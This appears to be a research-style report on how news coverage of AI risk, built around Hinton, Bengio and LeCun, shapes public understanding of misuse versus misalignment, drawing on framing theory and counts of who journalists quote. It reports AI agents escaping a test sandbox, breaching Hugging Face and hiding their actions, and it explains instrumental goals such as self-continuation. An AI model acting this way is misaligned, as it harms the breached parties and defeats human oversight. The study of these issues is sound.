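# How news coverage of AI risk built around famous scientists shapes public understanding of alignment

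## What alignment, misuse and framing mean, and who the famous scientists are

News coverage of AI risk reports on the harm AI might do, from computer crime to human extinction. Much of it reaches the public through a few famous researchers, above all Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the technology behind today's AI and now warn about it. Communication researchers use the term "personalization" for telling an issue through a person. In October 2026, for instance, about 400 scientists signed an open letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reported the letter under a headline about Hinton, who was answering Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. Huang had said all of Hinton's predictions were wrong.

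A famous scientist in a news story may draw people to a hard subject, or may leave them with little more than a name and a frightening number. News coverage can also place warnings about AI beside or inside entertainment, and a single story can fail to distinguish the harm people do with AI from the harm an AI system does when nobody has directed it to.

### One break-in, two causes

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm.

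Suppose a company that hosts other people's software discovers that an AI agent, a program that can take actions on its own, used an unpatched flaw to run code on its systems and copy passwords. In one version, a criminal rented the agent, told it to break in and sold the passwords. In the other, nobody wanted the company attacked. Engineers at an AI developer were testing the agent's hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and it escaped and broke into the company's network in order to finish the test.

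Something close to the unrequested break-in happened in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, without authorization, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026).

The company loses the same passwords either way. If a criminal intended the theft, the police know whom to look for, though the developer may share the blame if it ignored obvious signs of abuse. If there was no criminal, responsibility falls on whoever built, tested and ran the agent. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise called the July breach the “responsibility of OpenAI management”, as Forlini (2026) notes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

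The remedies also differ, and they sometimes conflict. A government can prosecute the criminal, and a developer can check who its customers are and train the model to refuse. These measures don't stop an agent that escapes from the developer's own test. The remedies there are different training, stronger containment and outside inspection before anyone runs the system. Making a model more obedient to its user would help with misalignment, but it would also make the model more useful to criminals. Some measures, such as patching a server, work against both, which is one reason people confuse the two cases.

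The definition refers to what “developers and users” intend, and the criminal is a user. A model that follows his orders is aligned with him but not with its developer, who presumably wanted it to refuse. Some researchers would therefore count a failed refusal as an alignment failure as well. The distinction that matters for news readers is still whether anyone wanted the break-in.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio explains to lay readers how a model can come to do something nobody asked for. Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to imitate a large share of everything people have written, and because people write in pursuit of goals, it picks up some of those goals. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error. Developers score its behaviour and adjust the network to make high-scoring behaviour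 more likely. They reward correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, completed tasks in the outside world, and replies that human raters approve of.

A score is a stand-in for what the developers want. If it depends only on how many tests are finished, training will favour whatever finishes tests, which may include going through another company's server. Bengio adds that staying in operation and gaining control of one's surroundings are useful steps toward almost any goal. Researchers call these instrumental goals, and the behaviour can appear even if no developer rewarded it directly. Bengio presents all this as hypotheses. He also warns that when he writes that a system "seeks" something, he is using shorthand for a mechanism, as people do when they say a plant seeks sunlight, and not claiming that the system is conscious.

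Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's future. Misalignment can occur without either. A chatbot that flatters people because raters liked flattery is misaligned, but its developer can still retrain it or switch it off. The agent that got into the company's network was beyond anyone's control until somebody noticed and shut it down. To cause human extinction, a failure would have to be vast and impossible to reverse. Each of these steps needs its own argument, and a reader can accept that the July breach was misalignment while doubting the larger claims.

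Reference works on AI risk keep the categories separate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, so the two break-ins would fall under different headings. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats malfunction as necessary for loss of control and divides it into misalignment, where the system's goals depart from what people intended, and “pure malfunction”, where the system stops working as intended without such a departure, as a buggy program does.

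Everyday usage is less consistent, even among researchers, so it is understandable if newspaper readers are unsure what "alignment" means. A founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that researchers worried about extinction adopted the broad term "AI safety" around 2015, partly to gain legitimacy. The term also covered problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and others then adopted "alignment" for the narrower problem of a superintelligent system going rogue. More recently, a researcher told the director, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", which reverses the older usage.

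### Three scientists and one breach

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind current AI. Journalists call all three "godfathers" of AI.

Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk about AI's dangers, as CBS News reported in *“Godfather of artificial intelligence” leaves Google*, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics the next year. He wants independent evaluators to test models, and he puts the chance that AI will destroy the human race within the next few decades at 10% to 20%. Huang called the figure “not grounded on science”. In an interview that Constantin summarizes, Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

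Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). He founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design, and he wants treaties and international institutions like those for nuclear weapons. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), an essay in TIME, Bengio called the year's security incidents a “real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI”.

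LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. He told Forlini that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In Seoul that October he called an AI takeover science fiction, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24. He argued that present systems are not clever enough to control people and that progress comes gradually in many separate areas, so no system will suddenly appear and dominate everyone.

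LeCun interprets the July breach differently from Hinton and Bengio. He told Forlini that the agents were “doing exactly what they've been asked to do” and that the sandboxes were “leaky and horribly designed”. In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton also says the agents had orders to work out how to exploit a software flaw, but he stresses that they then worked together and hid their actions from the researchers. Bengio likewise writes of agents that coordinated toward goals nobody had specified.

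LeCun, Hinton and Bengio hardly dispute the events, but they disagree about the cause. LeCun blames the sandbox, while Hinton and Bengio blame what training had made the agents likely to do. LeCun is surely right that a sound sandbox would have prevented this breach. But the flaw in the sandbox doesn't explain why the agents used it, and it is odd to describe concealment as following instructions. The larger disagreement is about the future. If engineers can always build the next sandbox well enough, LeCun's calm is reasonable. If more capable systems will find flaws faster than people fix them, then developers need to fix the behaviour itself, which Bengio argues means changing the principles by which they train the most advanced models.

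### How a story suggests a cause

When three experts take one event and each stresses a different part of it, they are framing. The standard definition comes from Entman (1993), in *Framing*. To frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, so as to promote a particular reading. Frames can do four things: define a problem, diagnose its causes, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. A given text need not do all four. Applied to the break-in, the scheme gives something like this:

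| | Misuse | Misalignment | Poor engineering (LeCun's reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A crime against the company | A system did what nobody intended | A test leaked into the real world |
| Cause | A criminal with a capable tool | Goals that training produced | A badly built sandbox |
| Moral judgment | The criminal is guilty | The developer ran a system it could not vouch for | The developer's managers were careless |
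| Remedy | Prosecution, customer checks, refusals | Different training, outside testing | Better security |

In framing, omission matters as much as emphasis. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was worded as “200 people will be saved”, 72% chose it over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same option was worded as “400 people will die”, 22% chose it.

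That result is striking partly because the two versions were logically identical, and news stories almost never are. A report that frames the breach as misalignment will usually contain facts that a crime report lacks, so a reader who changes her mind after reading it may have learned something. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own ideas to what they read. He also argues that journalists can follow the rules of objectivity and scatter some opposing facts through a story without changing its dominant frame. A paragraph from LeCun near the end of a Hinton interview, for example, might leave the interview's frame unchanged.

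Four other ideas from communication research bear on famous messengers.

Agenda-setting is the claim that news coverage affects which issues people consider important, whatever they believe about those issues. In the classic test, during the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw compared the issues that undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, ranked highest with the issues the news had stressed, and found a close match. The match can't show whether the coverage shaped voters' priorities or followed them, but later experimenters did change viewers' priorities by altering news broadcasts.

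In his 1991 book *Is Anyone Responsible?*, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic framing, which presents an issue through one person or event, from thematic framing, which presents it through causes, trends and context. In his experiments, viewers who saw poverty through the story of one poor person tended to hold poor people responsible for it, while viewers who saw figures and policies looked more to society and government. Resolve Philly (2022), a journalism organization, has turned this concern and Entman's four functions into questions for reporters, such as whether a story dwells on a symptom without explaining its root cause. Iyengar's findings apply imperfectly to AI coverage, because his individuals were the people whose situation needed explaining, whereas Hinton appears in stories to explain AI risk. A profile of him probably won't lead readers to blame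 him for the breach, although some may, since he helped to invent the technology. It is more likely to lead them to see the issue as a quarrel between characters. The headline of Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), for example, describes the article as a “who's who in the global fight over the risks of AI”.

A source cue is information about who is speaking that readers use as a shortcut for judging a claim. This is reasonable because hardly anyone can check an argument about reinforcement learning, and trusting a person with a record in the subject is better than guessing. Kennedy (2026) expresses this reasoning in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* when she asks of Hinton, “why wouldn't you listen to a man who's devoted his life” to the science of AI? The shortcut becomes a problem when the same cue supports opposing claims. Ma's headline calls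 Hinton a godfather of AI and Forlini's gives LeCun the same title, but the two articles, published five days apart, report opposite opinions.

Audiences can also rely on this cue for claims outside a speaker's expertise. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, complained about television interviews with a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had warned of extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus grants that the man could testify to what his colleagues thought, but says other claims were outside his expertise and that the media too rarely make the distinction. The same distinction applies to Hinton. He knows as well as anyone how neural networks learn, but his figure of 10% to 20% for human extinction is a well-informed man's judgment about a question other than the one he won his prize for. No experiment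 yields such a figure, so Huang is right on that narrow point, but that doesn't mean the risk is small.

The last idea is the social amplification of risk, a framework that Roger Kasperson and colleagues published in 1988. They observed that public alarm about a hazard often bears little relation to the damage expected from it. Information about the hazard passes through what they called stations, such as scientists, newsrooms, campaign groups and government agencies, and each may strengthen or weaken the signal. The public response then affects laws, sales and trust. News of the July breach spread this way. OpenAI disclosed it, journalists asked famous scientists about it, and in September Hinton was among the experts at a closed briefing for US senators, after which he told reporters that Congress might have one year left to act. The framework describes this process well, but it is loose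 as a theory because it allows for both amplification and its opposite, and so rarely rules anything out.

### What makes a scientist visible

Newsrooms were choosing a few scientists as spokesmen long before AI. Rae Goodell named the type in *The Visible Scientists* (1977), which grew out of her doctoral research at Stanford. *Standing in the limelight* (*Physics Today*, 1975) described her method. A panel of 24, most of them science news writers, named the scientists they judged most visible, and Goodell also conducted 95 interviews. The panel named 39 scientists, but attention was concentrated on a few, with 19 members naming the biologist and environmentalist Barry Commoner and 14 naming the biologist Paul Ehrlich.

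Goodell's visible scientists were articulate, controversial, colourful and reputable, and they worked on topics that were already hot. Most had firm standing in science before they entered public life. They then talked about policy more than research, “speaking from personal conscience, not group consensus”, as Goodell put it. She thought they did some good by reaching the public and stirring its interest, but according to *Physics Today* she also warned that news dominated by so few people tends to distort the issues. She wanted more scientists to speak, and each to make clear whether he was talking as an authority or as a concerned citizen. Nichols, reviewing the book in *The public perception of science* (1977), complained, with the US Congress in mind, of experts “whose expertise is often extended too far”.

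In *The New Celebrity Scientists* (2015), the media researcher Declan Fahy distinguishes celebrity scientists from scientists who are only visible. As The Eagle (2015) summarized it, a celebrity scientist's public and private lives merge, their image helps to sell things, and they come to stand for an abstract idea. Fahy's main example is the astronomer Carl Sagan, whose 1980 television series *Cosmos* reached half a billion viewers. The press even covered his turtlenecks and orange Porsche. In an extract from the book, *Carl Sagan, and the Rise of the ‘Celebrity Scientist’*, Fahy writes that scientists traditionally earned their reputation from peers who had checked their work, with the Nobel Prize as the highest recognition. Sagan and other visible scientists earned part of theirs outside science, through how they spoke and how interesting they were. Colleagues held that against Sagan,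 and Harvard refused him tenure, although he published about 500 papers.

Hinton and Bengio fit Goodell's description better than Fahy's, because they built their reputations by the traditional route and became famous with the public later. That makes them unusually strong source cues, since a sceptic cannot dismiss them as television personalities. The public seems to want this kind of credential. Rödder, Guenther and Joubert studied how people in Germany and South Africa see visible scientists. According to Civic Science Media's summary, respondents expected a solid professional reputation along with charisma and media skills. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many of the claims speculative. They remark that acclaimed scientists lend the idea considerable legitimacy and media attention, referring to signatories of open letters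 such as the 2023 statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is plausible, but they did not measure any effect on the news or its audience.

### Predictions and yardsticks

Together, these theories predict that coverage built around famous scientists will draw more attention to AI risk, because a Nobel laureate who fears his own field is newsworthy and repeated coverage makes an issue seem more important to the public. Readers should judge the claims largely by the scientist's reputation. They should also understand less about the mechanisms behind the risk than they would from a thematic report, because describing the scientist leaves less room to explain how AI systems are trained.

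The last prediction is the weakest. According to Ma's headline on a story about Hinton, AI might harm people “even without a bad actor”, which is the difference between the two break-ins. Bengio's essay is one of the plainer explanations of misalignment for lay readers, and his fame presumably brings people to it. A famous scientist can get an explanation of how misalignment causes harm into the news, but we need evidence to know how often journalists include it.

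Whether such coverage helps or distorts depends on what one wants from it, and four yardsticks cover most of what people seem to mean.

The simplest measure is attention, meaning whether more people notice AI risk and rank it higher among public problems after coverage of this kind. More attention helps only if the issue was getting less than it deserved, which critics of existential-risk warnings deny.

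A reader who understands the mechanism can tell a break-in that a criminal asked an AI to carry out from one that nobody requested, and can say roughly how training might lead to the second. Recognizing Hinton's name or being afraid of AI doesn't show that understanding.

Readers have an accurate picture of expert opinion when what they think AI researchers believe is close to what those researchers do believe, which surveys of researchers try to establish. Three prize-winners, two alarmed and one not, are not a representative sample of the field. Readers may conclude that experts agree if coverage features only Hinton, or that they are evenly divided if it sets him against LeCun.

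Another test of understanding is whether a reader's policy views fit the risk they fear. Someone who fears rogue systems but asks only for longer prison terms for hackers fails it, because that remedy addresses a different problem. The test does not favour any party or law. A reader who accepts LeCun's diagnosis and wants tougher sandboxes passes, as does one who agrees with Bengio and wants different training backed by treaties.

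## Who is quoted in AI news: counts of speakers and sources

Most people learn what AI researchers believe from the researchers whom journalists quote. Existing counts of speakers only partly support the idea that a few famous scientists dominate the coverage. Among academics, a handful get most of the attention. In AI news as a whole, though, journalists do most of the interpreting themselves, and people from companies speak at least as often as scientists.

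### How to count a speaker

In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025), Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker used content analysis to find out who had standing in the AI debate. They applied the same rules to every article to turn the coverage into numbers. A person has standing when the news quotes them as a speaker with a view, not when it only mentions them. For example, Hinton has standing in an article about his departure from Google if it quotes him explaining why he left.

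The researchers searched one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of four countries (the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland) for print articles containing "artificial intelligence" or its German equivalents. The articles ran from 14 November 2020 to 17 November 2022, just before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The researchers left out the abbreviation "AI" because it brought up too much irrelevant material, such as authors' initials, so the search will have missed some relevant articles. It returned 2,594 articles, and 1,588 remained after the researchers dropped those that mentioned AI only in passing.

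Eleven trained coders then read the articles and recorded each interpretation of AI, for example that it will enrich the economy or escape human control, along with who offered it. An article could contain several interpretations, and the coders recorded 6,841 in all.

Coders make mistakes and disagree, so researchers have several of them code the same articles independently and compare the results. The raw rate of agreement is too flattering, because people choosing at random would sometimes agree as well. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

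kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Zai and colleagues used a version of kappa in which chance agreement is one divided by the number of categories, or 12.5% for their eight groups of speakers. Their kappa for speakers was 0.72, which means coders agreed about 75% of the time. That is respectable for this kind of work, but coders still put roughly one speaker in four in different groups, so gaps of a point or two between groups don't mean much.

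The team also tried to do the job with software. A program picked out the names in each article and kept those that were the grammatical subject of a sentence, and two of the researchers sorted these names into groups. The results look like a description of a different debate:

| Group | Share according to human coders | Share according to software |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
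| Science | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Politics | 3.2% | 32.8% |

Software of this kind counts the people named in an article, whether or not they are speaking. If an article reports that the president signed an order on AI, the program adds one to the count for politics, even though the president has offered no view of the technology. A columnist who argues that AI will transform medicine rarely names herself, so the program misses her. Titles such as "president" and "MP" also make politicians unusually easy to detect. Some of the gap is due to a difference in units, since the coders counted interpretations and the program counted appearances of names. But several of the best-known findings on AI coverage are counts of names, and they should be treated with caution as evidence of who speaks in the news.

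Excluding journalists, business accounted for 36% of interpretations in the human coding, science for 31%, civil society (citizens, interest groups and non-scientific experts) for 23% and politics for 9%. The coders also recorded 277 interpretations of AI as humanity's downfall or as beyond human control. Journalists offered 175 of these and scientists only 21. Scientists called AI a revolutionary breakthrough far more often, in 97 statements. Scientists warning of catastrophe therefore rarely appeared in these eight newspapers in the two years before ChatGPT. If they are prominent in coverage of AI risk now, that is fairly new.

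### Ten scholars and three-quarters of the mentions

*Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), a study by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues for Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, is the classic evidence that journalists rely on a few experts. Brennen's team used Google Scholar to find the 150 most cited academics working on AI in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. They then searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets for each name alongside words related to AI, covering September 1980 to September 2019. Hinton and Bengio held their posts at Canadian universities, so presumably neither was in the sample.

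The ten most mentioned scholars received 76.9% of all mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States. On average, each of the British ten got about 47 times as many mentions as each of the other 140. More than half of the scholars in each country never appeared in the news, although together they accounted for more than half of the citations.

One can measure the mismatch by dividing a group's share of news mentions by its share of academic citations. A ratio of 1 would mean that journalists mentioned the group as often, relative to other groups, as academics cited it.

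| Group | Share of mentions | Share of citations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most mentioned, UK | 76.9% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Ten most mentioned, US | 70.0% | 7.9% | 8.9 |
| Ten most cited, UK | 7.5% | 27.4% | 0.3 |
| Ten most cited, US | 3.6% | 20.2% | 0.2 |
| Scholars with industry ties, UK | 56.6% | 15.0% | 3.8 |
| Scholars with industry ties, US | 71.9% | 19.3% | 3.7 |

The ratios for the most mentioned scholars exaggerate a little, because those scholars were selected for having many mentions. Comparing how concentrated news mentions and citations are is fairer. The ten most cited British scholars hold 27.4% of citations, but the ten most mentioned hold a share of news mentions 2.8 times as large. In the United States, the ratio is 3.5. In a statistical model that also accounted for factors such as gender and industry ties, scholars' citations showed no relationship to their news mentions.

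The mismatch isn't obviously bad. Citations show how useful other researchers find someone's work, which is a poor guide to whether that person can explain it or knows anything about the subject of a particular story. Two of the twelve scholars in the sample with more than 30 mentions each were philosophers. A philosopher who has thought for years about whether machines could threaten humanity may be a better source on that question than someone whose image-recognition method has 100,000 citations. The concentration is more troubling, because readers who hear only from the ten can't tell whether the other 140 agree, however good the ten are.

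Industry ties were the best predictor of how often scholars were mentioned. Scholars with such ties received an estimated 34.6 times as many mentions as others in Britain and 20.6 times as many in the United States, though these estimates are very uncertain. One possible reason is that companies have large press offices, and one journalist reported getting at least one email about AI every day. But fame may also have led to the industry ties, since technology companies were hiring prominent academics, often while letting them keep their university posts.

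Brennen and colleagues interviewed British technology journalists to find out why the same names kept coming up. The reason was mostly lack of time. Finding a new source takes effort, and that person may say nothing usable, while a proven source will supply a good quote before the deadline. One journalist said that “once you find somebody who has got a plausible manner and speaks well”, reporters stick with that person, perhaps for too long, especially in broadcasting. Some journalists at tabloids and online outlets also had readership targets for their articles, which pushed them towards reliable topics. Some interviewees admitted to taking quotes from press releases or other outlets' articles and rewriting the text around them, so one interview could lead to many appearances.

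Journalists can return to a familiar expert without judging that expert to be the best one, and each appearance makes the next more likely. Goodell's visible scientists of the 1970s were articulate and colourful, and these interviews suggest why such qualities are useful to journalists who are short of time. The interviews were British and took place before 2020, but deadlines have hardly eased since.

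### Bengio and Hinton in the Canadian press

Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, in *Entraîner l’actualité* (2023), used software to find names in 7,244 articles that two French-language and three English-language Canadian publications printed between 2012 and 2021. Bengio's name appeared 491 times in 344 articles and Hinton's 190 times in 117. Joëlle Pineau, who divided her time between McGill University and Facebook's Montreal laboratory, was named 48 times in 30 articles. The physicist Stephen Hawking was the only critic of AI to appear regularly, with 71 mentions, compared with 79 for the Terminator.

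Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) concluded in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, a summary for general readers, that technology journalists keep interviewing the same few pro-AI experts. That seems right among scientists, but Bengio appeared in only 4.7% of all the newspaper articles and Hinton in 1.6%. The true shares are somewhat higher, because the search also returned video-game reviews and articles about a financial company called iA.

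The counts also can't show what role Bengio and Hinton had in the articles. Bengio's name appeared 1.4 times per article and Hinton's 1.6 times. Journalists usually repeat a surname more often than that when they interview someone at length, so many of these may be passing mentions, unless the software missed some uses of the names.

The researchers also interviewed 14 journalists. One asked who could be better placed to talk about AI than “the one who is actually making it”. A freelancer admitted that it is hard to stay critical when facing Bengio, who knows so much more and explains it so well. Dandurand and colleagues object that these scientists were not neutral, since Bengio had co-founded an AI company, Element AI, and Hinton advised Google. They also complain that journalists quoted the scientists on matters beyond their research. In September 2020, for example, Bengio told the *Montreal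 Gazette* how governments should persuade people to use a Covid-19 app. However, the app came from Bengio's own institute, so he must have known something about it.

The count by Dandurand and colleagues ends in 2021 and covers a period when Bengio and Hinton mostly appeared as champions of AI. It is therefore no evidence about how newspapers covered the open letter Bengio signed in March 2023, which asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. After the letter, Dandurand and colleagues criticized the coverage for dwelling on alarming visions of a distant future and neglecting present harms such as racism and the exploitation of workers. They had earlier faulted the same scientists for promoting AI, and faulting them for frightening people about it is consistent with that, because the underlying complaint is that a small group sets the terms of the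 debate, whichever way it leans.

### Does it matter who is speaking?

The objection to experts with a stake in AI assumes that their stake affects what readers learn. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) provides some evidence. It analysed 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Three coders judged whether each article stressed AI's benefits or its drawbacks, and their agreement was generally high. They also noted whether the people quoted had a stake in the product under discussion, counting university researchers who were developing it.

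Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, 71% were mainly positive. The share was 46% for articles that also quoted others and 12% for articles that quoted nobody with a stake.

The subject of a story probably determines both its sources and its tone, so the gap, though large, doesn't show that quoting a developer makes an article more positive. A reporter calls the company for a story about its new product, and a lawyer for one about a wrongful arrest caused by face recognition. Journalists can also supply the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only invested people, 38% of those in the *New York Times* mainly stressed costs, against 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*.

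Former employees of technology companies are an exception to the pattern of cheerful insiders. They appeared in 32 of the articles, and 56% of those were mainly about costs. Vicsek and colleagues give the example of Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired from its ethical AI team. Hinton has since become the most famous member of this group. His warnings carry weight partly because he has left Google and no longer has an employer's interest in reassuring people. Bengio, by contrast, has a stake in the remedy he recommends through his non-profit, LawZero, much as LeCun's company gives him a stake in AI going well. These stakes don't make either man wrong, but a good article would mention them.

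### After ChatGPT

The launch of ChatGPT changed both the amount of coverage and its language. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, from the six months before the launch and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842.

They then ran software over the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI to label the kind of situation that particular words call up. The verb "warn", for instance, implies somebody who warns and something they warn about. Linguists also call such a situation a frame, but this sense has little to do with Entman's. After the launch, words about making statements and words about leadership made up a larger share of the language, and the share of words about warning roughly tripled. Since the number of sentences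 about AI had grown about sevenfold, the sites were printing about twenty times as many warnings as before.

Ryazanov and colleagues infer that experts and leaders had become more prominent in the news. That is plausible, but their method records wording, not speakers. "Statement" also covers sentences in which a chatbot "said" something or a newspaper "reported" it. "Leadership" covers titles such as "CEO", and their example is a sentence about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The growth could therefore come more from executives than from scientists. The change also cannot be attributed to ChatGPT alone, because the six months after its launch included the open letter of March 2023 and Hinton's departure from Google.

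*Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, a German study by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, is the best source on who was actually quoted in this period. It covers 905 articles about text-generating AI, published between November 2022 and April 2024 in ten newspapers and magazines, from the tabloid *BILD* to the weekly *Die Zeit*. The researchers used software to find names, as others had, but a human coder then removed anyone the article did not quote. This left 1,247 appearances by people who said something about the technology.

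People from business appeared 375 times, people from science 372 times, and politicians and officials 149 times. The most quoted individuals were Elon Musk, with 33 appearances, and Sam Altman, with 32, together about 5% of the total. About 83% of the people quoted appeared only once.

This is compatible with the finding that ten scholars take three-quarters of the mentions, because the two studies divide by different totals. Brennen and colleagues measured how attention was shared among highly cited academics only, while Lüders and colleagues looked at everyone. A few professors can dominate the quotes from professors and still be a small part of what readers see, because executives, teachers, novelists and ordinary users are also quoted.

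The more original part of the German study classifies speakers by their kind of expertise. Lüders and colleagues distinguish people who can build AI systems ("performative" expertise), people who study how the systems work and what their limits are ("epistemic" expertise), and people who assess the technology's ethical and social consequences ("moral" expertise). Of roughly 730 appearances by speakers with some expertise, 41% were by builders, 25% by moral experts and only 20% by epistemic experts. Nearly all the epistemic experts were scientists, but many other scientists appeared as moral experts. The researchers conclude that the coverage lacked independent assessment of how the technology works.

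Who gets quoted directly affects whether readers can understand alignment. To judge whether an AI agent broke into a company because of its training or because of a flaw in its sandbox, readers need to hear from someone who understands how training shapes behaviour and doesn't work for the developer. A builder may understand this well but has an interest in the answer. An ethicist can say who ought to be responsible but may not know why the agent did it. In these newspapers, people with epistemic expertise made up 12% of speakers.

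The shortage may be smaller than it looks. Coders could infer expertise from a person's job, so anyone from an AI company counted as a builder, even a scientist explaining how a language model works. Articles may therefore have included such explanations, though not from independent sources. Agreement between coders on the type of expertise also fell below 0.8, the usual threshold for firm conclusions, and Lüders and colleagues call this result tentative.

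They also tracked the speakers month by month. At first, most of those quoted were people who used ChatGPT or were affected by it. In April 2023, just after the open letter, experts overtook them. Builders rose to 35% of the speakers and moral experts to 18%, while users and those affected fell to 15%. The public warning seems to have led journalists to seek out experts, but they quoted builders more often than critics. This was only one month, and the shift didn't last.

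Researchers often describe AI news as led by industry, and the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* does too. Whether that is true depends on the count used. In a 2018 study of British coverage, Brennen and colleagues found that 33% of sources came from industry and 17% from universities, or about two to one. In the eight newspapers that Zai and colleagues coded, business led science by only 1.2 to one, and in Germany the two were level. These figures don't establish a trend, because the studies cover different countries and count different things.

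The German count, the most recent of these, ends in April 2024, before Hinton won his Nobel Prize and more than two years before the breach of Hugging Face. It therefore can't show whether journalists now quote him and Bengio more often. None of these researchers separately counted who was quoted in articles about AI risk. A few scientists could easily dominate those articles and still be a small share of the people quoted in AI coverage overall, most of which is about products, business and everyday use.

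## Which risks AI news reports, and whether it separates misuse from misalignment

News stories about harm from AI mostly describe lost jobs, manipulated elections, invaded privacy and bias, and a small minority mention human extinction. It is harder to tell how often journalists distinguish misuse from misalignment, because researchers who count risks in the news have used categories that combine misalignment with other things. Individual stories provide some evidence. One Fortune headline about Hinton made the distinction, while several headlines about AI models that broke into real companies during tests got the cause wrong or left it out.

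### How much of the coverage is about extinction

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos produced two large counts of the risks in AI news. One of them, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), covers English-language articles from 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers started with about 1.2 million links and kept those to national news sites whose political leaning had been assessed by the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check. They couldn't retrieve most of the remaining texts because of paywalls and dead links, which left 42,853 articles, 43% of them American.

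GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, picked out the articles that reported some effect of AI and summarized each harm in one sentence. This gave 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these sentences into categories by hand, with almost perfect agreement, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. An article can count in several categories.

| Category | Share of articles reporting a harm |
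|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, manipulation, politics) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination, crime) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health, lost creativity) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (child abuse, hate, sexual images) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Only 38% of the AI articles reported any harm, so existential risk appeared in about 3% of all AI articles. Its rank of fifth out of six categories overstates how common it was, because the researchers dropped six other categories that GPT-4o recognized too poorly. If one counts individual harms in all twelve, existential risk ranks ninth. GPT-4o recognized existential risk well, finding 95% of the sentences that the researchers had given that label. However, about a quarter of the sentences it put in the category belonged elsewhere, so the true share is probably a little lower.

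The second count, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used a similar method and covered the same period in six countries, but it took seven ready-made categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. Nearly two-thirds of the 12,385 articles that reported a harm were American.

Misuse was the most common category in Britain (38.0%), Australia, India and Israel. Socioeconomic and environmental harm was the most common in the United States (37.4%) and South Africa (44.7%). The category that contains misalignment, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", ranged from 14.4% in Australia to 21.4% in Israel, and was less common than misuse in every country.

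American outlets also differed by politics, though not sharply. Those that the rating service put on the right stressed misuse most, in 43.1% of their articles about harm, and those on the left stressed socioeconomic harm most, in 36.7%. But left-wing outlets reported misuse almost as often, at 36.2%, and outlets just right of centre, such as Forbes and Fortune, reported socioeconomic harm more than any other group, at 40.2%. The finding about the right therefore rests on a small set of articles, 5.8% of the American sample, and about three-quarters of those came from Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller.

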